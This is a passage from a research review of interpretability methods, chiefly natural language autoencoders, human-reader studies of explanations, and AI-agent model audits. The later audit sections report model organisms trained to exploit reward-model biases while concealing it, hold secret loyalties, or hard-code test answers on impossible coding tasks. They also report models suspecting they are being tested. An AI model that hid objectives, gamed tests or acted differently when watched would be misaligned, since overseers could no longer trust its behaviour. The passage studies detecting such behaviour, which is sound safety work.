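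This seems right about the score, but the edits show that the descriptive words can matter. The word "rabbit" made a difference to the reconstruction, and adding that difference as a vector changed the ending, so the vector was related to the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction, so their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to descriptions of what an activation does is too strong.

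An edit supports a description only to the extent that it rules out alternatives. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd-numbered answers more common, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards even numbers, might respond to the edit in the same way.

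They suggest using the editing method as a routine check. A researcher would edit the part of the explanation that describes the activation's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that part. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and observe the output. For the explanation about bad news, one could change "soften" to "exaggerate" and see whether the reply becomes more alarming. This applies the basic idea of activation patching, but derives the replacement from a sentence.

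### What a reader can learn from an explanation

Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that a reader understands the explanation correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this using ideas from emergent communication, the study of how agents that are trained together develop a shared language. Take any NLA and swap the words "reward" and "penalty" wherever the verbalizer writes them. Then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. Every reconstruction is exactly the same as before, so every reconstruction score is too, but a human reader now learns the opposite of what the original explanation said. The same holds for any consistent change of wording, σ:

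r(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = r(z)

The proof doesn't show that real NLAs develop such private meanings. The early training on Claude's summaries and the penalty for departing from it both make private meanings less likely. Denamganaï therefore also tested what readers could learn from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using about 95 real conversations for each.

For every conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of it and then up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims. For example, a false version might change "trademark" to "copyright". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that fitted it best. Its score was the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half. Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations of other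 conversations and calculated a gain:

gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma, it was about 25%. When the same reader had the conversation itself, the gain was 92–100%. The explanations did identify the conversation fairly well. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the reader scored 0.857 for Qwen, where chance is 0.5.

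The verbalizer may not cause all of this loss. A linear probe trained to recover the gist of a conversation from the activation also gained only 17% on the false accounts, and its gain was not significant when the true account was reworded. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not contain every detail in an accessible form.

Private meanings don't seem to be why readers had trouble. Denamganaï also turned each NLA's reconstructor into a reader that compared the explanation with each account in activation space. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own, although it had never trained with the model that wrote them. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's when the accounts kept their original wording. Gemma's pair may therefore share some conventions that outsiders miss, but readers had trouble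 with Qwen's NLA too.

Replacing the NLA with another method didn't help either. With the logit lens, the reader's gain was at most 7%. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, the gain was 19% on Gemma, though Denamganaï gave the oracle only one general request. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles for Qwen3 models often gave vague answers, and that their successes often came from paraphrasing nearby text.

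A reader who has the conversation can check facts about it without an NLA, so the more important case is a fact about the model that the conversation doesn't reveal. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer D, and had them reply with a single letter. The hint had caused the answer if a model chose D with the hint but B without it, but not if the model would have chosen D anyway. The conversations look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires an extra run without the hint.

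A linear probe could partly distinguish hint-driven cases from the others using the activation just before the answer. It ranked a random hint-driven case above a random other case 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations gained at most 8%.

These explanations all came from a single token position, and a hint might well appear in the explanation of an earlier token. But that would show only that the model had read the hint, which is already clear from the conversation. To be useful here, an explanation would have to show whether the hint changed the answer.

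## Experiments with human readers

Most of the readers in the last two sections were language models. Experiments with people cost more, and most of them have used systems far simpler than a language model. These experiments measure how quickly people can use an explanation, how well they predict the model's outputs, whether they catch its mistakes, and how much they trust it. The same change to an explanation can affect these outcomes differently. For example, when Yin and Neubig added a foil (an alternative output to contrast with the model's actual one) to their explanations, readers' ratings improved much more than their predictions did.

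### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender. They read explanations on paper and, after each song, said why they thought the system had picked it.

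The recommender chose artists that similar listeners liked, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The most sound explanation showed a sample of those trees. A less sound one showed a single tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one question, such as how loud the song was. The more complete explanations listed more similar listeners, and the most complete also had a flowchart of the whole process.

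Each participant received a score from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the system. The group with the most sound and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most of that group scored near the bottom, as did most people whose explanations were sound but incomplete. Participants with the most sound explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 for the others.

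Oversimplifying the explanation reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who were shown the one-question decision tree, and one of them could not see why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. But people shown this tree couldn't tell what was wrong with the explanation. They rated it as slightly more sound than complete, although it was actually more complete than sound.

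Each group had four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The scoring may also favour more complete explanations, because they give people more correct statements to repeat.

### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much different kinds of length in an explanation hinder readers. The researchers invented rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the roughly 370 who passed the practice questions.

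A rule could define a new concept, such as "bad weather" for "raining or snowing", and then use it in several lines. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
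| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out each time | +13.0 seconds | +7.9 seconds |

Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and people took longer instead.

A new concept therefore slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. This is a problem for explanations of circuits, which are full of new concepts. The account of the Mary and John circuit has seven classes of heads, with names such as "S-inhibition heads". A first-time reader might do better with a longer account that avoids the names, though a specialist who uses them every day presumably would not. The experiment didn't test this, since every question concerned a new alien and nobody had time to get used to a concept. All the explanations were also correct, so the experiment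 measured how much complexity hinders readers, but not how much a short explanation misleads them when it is wrong.

Working out what a component does takes much longer than applying a rule. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at images that activated a feature of a vision model, named the concept, and estimated how strongly other images would activate it. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features. At that rate, one person would need about 290 hours for the roughly 1,400 features in an unpruned attribution graph for a 14-token prompt.

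### Transparent models and unusual apartments

For a very simple model, an explanation can be short and perfectly accurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how such a model works helps people. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. One version used two facts about each apartment, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Another used eight facts, but gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions.

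In the first two experiments, people also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-fact formula did best, while those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would catch a mistake. The formula overpriced the apartment because it added the full amount for every bathroom.

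| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual layouts | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, saying that people who were studying the formula failed to notice the odd layout. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask anyone to guess the model's prediction. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people who could work out the model's high prediction then stuck close to it.

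The results for trust were weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-fact one. The second experiment found no clear difference. People who saw the two-fact formula did not follow the model's predictions more closely in either experiment, though on ordinary apartments they would have done better to copy the predictions than to adjust them.

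The same short, accurate explanation made people better at predicting the model and worse at correcting it. Many studies measure only prediction, so they would not detect the second effect.

### Predicting a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test of prediction, using two small neural networks. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations, so each student served as their own baseline. Because half of the outputs were wrong, knowing the right answer did not help students predict them.

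The students tried four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. LIME gives weights to the most important words or facts, and Anchor gives a condition that nearly guarantees the output. A prototype is a similar example from the training data, and a decision boundary explanation shows small edits that would change the output.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% |
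| LIME | +1.0 points | +11.3 points |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the 11.3-point gain is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the same responses by type of test, prototypes significantly improved students' predictions of how an edit would change an output, by 9.5 points. These are two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error are around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

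In one example, the network classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so Anchor's condition no longer applied and gave the students no guidance. Anchor had identified a sufficient condition for the output, but the students needed to know what was necessary. Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this review were correct.

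The students gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. The ratings also did not predict which explanations would help. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a more positive result, in which people successfully guessed a model's output from the explanation alone. But an explanation can reveal the output it explains, so Hase and Bansal tested their students on inputs other than the ones explained.

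### Feature descriptions for AI experts

More recent work has tested people on the internal features of language models. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) followed up the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that a formal language might describe features more precisely than English. The paper's language has a few basic elements, which stand for an exact string, the forms of a word, or a category of words. It describes a feature that is active on times followed by "p.m." as a time category followed by the exact string "p.m."

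The median description in this language had 41 characters, compared with 139 for the English descriptions. The researchers gave 24 AI experts at their own institution descriptions of 12 features of GPT-2 Small. The descriptions were accurate in both forms. For each description, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the first three phrases minus the activation for the fourth.

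The experts did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one on 9 of the 12 features. The extra detail in the English descriptions often misled them. One feature was active on "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One expert therefore wrote a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to", thinking it would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

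Brevity could also lead readers to write worse examples. One feature was active on days of the week in full sentences, but its formal description mentioned only days of the week. Many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned days "indicating specific events", which prompted longer and better examples.

Huang and colleagues had worried that a formal language would require training, but the experts needed only a short introduction and asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the formal ones. These results are encouraging for short descriptions, though the sample is small and the task covers only what activates a feature, not its effects.

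### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

People often read an explanation to decide whether to accept a model's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal (a different Bansal), Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in earlier studies of such decisions. Explanations had helped people, but the AI alone was more accurate than they were, so accepting every answer would have worked better still. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online.

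In two of the three tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third task used logic questions from the US law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65% of them. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words behind its answer were also highlighted. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task.

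This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, which may have taught people to rely on it less.

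For the logic questions, a researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers. When the AI chose a wrong answer, readers saw a plausible argument for it. Explanations can evidently make readers more likely to accept an answer even when, as here, they contain no information about the model.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar with explanations written by a language model. They had GPT-4o predict whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a class, and explain each prediction. The explanations were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions, and a quarter of the participants saw only the predictions.

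Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw predictions alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. About 30% of participants who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

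GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the newer ones to give very different results, but they didn't test those on people. Their study didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful, so it can't show whether faithful explanations would have helped people reject wrong answers. They cite an experiment on picking mushrooms in which explanations improved decisions, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

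### Why short explanations appeal

People like explanations in ordinary language. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study on spotting fake reviews, participants preferred them to highlighted words on all six qualities they rated, with the largest difference in understandability. According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and others (2025) found that general users judged stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical explanations alone about nine times in ten. The stories also tended to improve measured understanding of the model.

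But Marusich and colleagues also cite experiments by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

Simple explanations may appeal to readers partly because people generally prefer simple causes. As Lage and colleagues note, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. Lombrozo asked people to explain an imaginary patient's symptoms by one disease or by two. When two diseases were the more probable explanation, people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they chose two over one.

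This preference is often sensible. Suppose a disease found in one person in 1,000 causes both symptoms, and two unrelated diseases, each found in one person in 100, cause one symptom each. Only one person in 10,000 would have both unrelated diseases, so the single disease is ten times as likely. But if each of the two unrelated diseases affects one person in ten, one person in 100 has both, and the two-disease explanation is ten times as likely as the single disease.

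A neural network often resembles the second case. Many components contribute to an output at once, so we have little reason to expect a single internal cause. The explanation based on cryptographic keys was attractive because it attributed the output to one feature, but it was wrong. Simplicity is a better guide to a model's behaviour than to its internal causes. For example, the only-once rule applies to thousands of prompts, and anyone can test it on new ones.

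A short explanation can also hide how little the reader has understood. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write down step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. "The model picks the name that has appeared only once" could easily create the same illusion because it sounds like a mechanism. A reader who tried to write down the steps would find that the sentence leaves out how the model detects the repetition and what it does next.

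Readers' ratings are an unreliable measure of explanations. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, ratings followed readers' speed quite closely, though people who finished sooner also earned more per hour. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, ratings did not predict readers' accuracy. A high rating may therefore mostly reflect how easy an explanation was to read.

### Engineers and auditors

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who spent perhaps 20 minutes pricing apartments or judging reviews. An engineer repairing a model or an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would have more time and expertise, and could run further experiments. They might cope better with a long table and be more suspicious of a fluent sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that expertise can distort results, because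 an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

Studies with more technical tools often have different aims. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 computer science students try a program for exploring a language model's features, mainly to evaluate the program. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to investigate a classifier however they liked. Such open-ended sessions can show how people search for an explanation, but they can't measure how much better people understand the model as a result.

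Larger experiments tend to measure people's decisions about something other than the model. For example, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recruited 1,277 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. An explanation could help them by pointing out a clue in the text, even if no model had used it.

No controlled experiment seems to have given some readers patching results and others a sentence about the same output, so the central comparison between dense causal explanations and simple sentences is apparently untested on people. The closest study, by Boggust and colleagues, compared two kinds of description, neither of which included the effects of an intervention on an output.

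Such an experiment could be run with GPT-2 Small. Engineers could receive a table of 144 recovery scores for a Mary and John prompt, a sentence saying that the model picks the name that appears only once, both, or neither. They would then predict the model's output on altered prompts, including some with two Marys or with "the keys", and choose which heads to remove to change its answer. The sentence would probably help more with predicting outputs on ordinary prompts, and the table with choosing heads. The results on "the keys" are much harder to guess, because neither explanation indicates that the model will fail there.

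## Experiments with AI readers and use in model audits

Researchers can also test explanations on an AI agent, a language model that works through a long task using tools. Unlike a person, an agent can repeat a test thousands of times without remembering the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had an agent investigate each of 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

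Agents also matter as readers because they now do much of the auditing. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found its habit of ignoring surprising results from tools. Results from experiments with agents may not apply to people, though, because an agent can read hundreds of descriptions without tiring and may already be good at guessing how another language model will behave.

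### Predicting the effect of an edit

If an explanation identifies the cause of a behaviour, it should help a reader predict which changes to the prompt would stop it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a large test on this idea. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for behaviours that nobody planted:

1. The target model answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
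2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours, and writes a yes/no question that detects each one.
3. Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model counts how many answers show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

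In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower" it appeared in 57% of answers, and even with a comment explaining what the parameters did, it appeared in 73%. Gemma seems to have inferred the range from the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

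Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and left out those in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script changed the rate by only about 7 points, so the claim about that edit is false. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because Opus had selected each edit as worth trying.

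After removing claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. A second agent then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which the agent can question about any part of the transcript
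- an NLA, which describes the activations at up to 32 positions per call
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions, with a short description of each

The score is the AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma with agents from three companies:

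| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and the NLA lowered Gemini's score substantially. The tools didn't help Opus on Qwen3-8B either. More tool calls, more positions, and restoring the claims that the researchers had filtered out made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions for each tool overnight, but this didn't help.

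The tools' output did affect Opus's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and in more than four-fifths of these changes it switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy changed little.

In one case, the NLA's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked about streamers on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. Opus gave the true claim a probability of 0.56 from the transcript alone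 and 0.32 with the NLA's descriptions.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser clues appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001, presumably because the transcript Opus read already contained the same patterns.

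This is less surprising because an activation comes from a single run of the model, while a causal claim compares that run with another in which something was different. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. They suggest that finding causes may require access to the model's weights or circuits.

CHIVE doesn't show whether activation patching would have done better than text. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and all other interventions, because an agent that can intervene could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. They therefore compared only the transcript and three ways of putting activations into words. Anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt, but the researchers regard the test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether an unspoken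 suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour.

Explanations in a model's own words can also miss the cause. Karvonen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering prompts, one of which asked it to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

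### NLAs in real audits

Auditors often start with a strange transcript and no particular edit to ask about. NLAs have a better record at suggesting what might explain such a transcript. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other.

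The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer while reading the problem and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that Opus had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

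They then checked the idea with an attribution graph. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" that were active while Opus was reading the problem contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of explanation, because the text was quick to read and suggested where to look, and the graph provided causal evidence that the text could not.

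Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed even to finding these hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. The NLA's hypothesis was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour. For the arithmetic problem, it was the first guess every time.

This objection is fair, but the NLA can still be useful. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have affected what they included. An auditor with three plausible guesses also has to decide which to investigate first, and seeing "Russian" repeatedly at early tokens is a reason to start with the training data. CHIVE suggests that NLAs are not generally good at choosing between hypotheses, but its hypotheses were about edits to the prompt, not faults in the training data.

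Some audit questions, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, have no known answer to check explanations against. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA explanations indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether this measure changes as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. They warn against taking the percentages literally, because a transcript counts if the explanation of any one of 50 sampled tokens shows suspicion.

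### The hidden-objective benchmark

The best quantitative evidence for NLAs in auditing comes from a model with a known hidden objective. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal what it was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the common cause of the model's odd habits.

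Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of audits when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, then read NLA explanations that described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

Several details limit what we can conclude from this:

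- NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so the auditor has to choose a suitable layer.
- The NLA started as a copy of the target, and so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. An explanation that mentions the study may come partly from those weights and not from the activation.
- The NLA helped agents connect the habits to a single cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.
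- When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The second point matters less to an auditor, who would want to learn about the secret either way, than to someone who wants an accurate account of what a particular activation contains.

### Implanted and natural behaviours

The difference between this benchmark and CHIVE probably comes largely from how the behaviours arose. When researchers train a model to hide a secret word such as "moon", the word tends to show up in its activations even in unrelated conversations. An agent can list the concepts active at the start of the reply and flag any that don't appear in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing NLAs, without retraining, on 12 secret-word models, and the explanations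 contained the word at 14–27% of positions.

This strategy fails for Gemma's mistake with randomNum. The names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, but they are already in the prompt, so the agent would expect to find them in an activation. The agent needs to know whether the names affected the answer, and it can't learn that from a list of what is active.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that even implanted behaviours differ greatly in how easily they can be recovered from a model's activations. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Researchers usually add a quirk in a narrow round of training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed it into the data for one of the model's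 original training stages, which is more realistic, the quirk was often harder to find. It was generally harder still to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural. A model's results on checks for such damage predict how well an interpretability tool recovers its implanted behaviour. A tool's success on one implanted behaviour may therefore depend as much on how the model was trained as on the tool.

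AuditBench covers 14 implanted behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The benchmark's five tools based on model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The agent did best, succeeding in 58.0% of audits, with a tool that used no internals and had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

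Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that contained the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. With a model that opposed AI regulation, features about regulation did lead agents to ask the right questions, and they succeeded in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1. The agents also sometimes followed false leads from noisy tools and neglected approaches that would have worked.

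### More training does not always help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that NLAs generally did better on their tests as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used tests closer to the work of an auditor. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four recipes three times each. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the remaining 400 had mixed effects:

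| What the explanation should reveal | Change after round 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| A plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem | Declined |
| When the author of a passage was writing | Declined |
| How old the author of a blog post was | Flat |
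| Whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer | Flat |

In the last test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the marked option, a judge read the NLA's explanation and tried to decide whether Qwen would have answered correctly without the mark. This is the same kind of question as in CHIVE, and none of the improved recipes helped much with it.

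Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible reasons for these patterns. First, activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which would explain the flat result on hints. Second, other information may be present but not worth the space. The scores for mathematics and historical period fell while the NLAs were still improving at reconstruction, so training may have replaced useful statements with others that did more to identify the activation. Third, the skills that kept improving may take longer to learn. An auditor who picks the NLA with the best reconstruction score could therefore get a worse tool for some purposes.

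The authorship tests show that these explanations can contain information a reader would otherwise miss. Qwen was usually better at guessing an author's age, era or native language from the NLA's descriptions of a text than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at guessing from the text alone, so there was less for an NLA to add. This may partly explain why the tools didn't help in CHIVE, where a strong model was reading transcripts from weaker ones.

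Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate but less sensitive to added concepts. Using it throughout training mainly made them vaguer. For a text about a Korean language programme at a university, the ordinary NLA produced a false link to Loyola University Chicago. The NLA trained this way throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is more accurate mostly because it makes fewer specific claims.

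### Training models to predict their own behaviour

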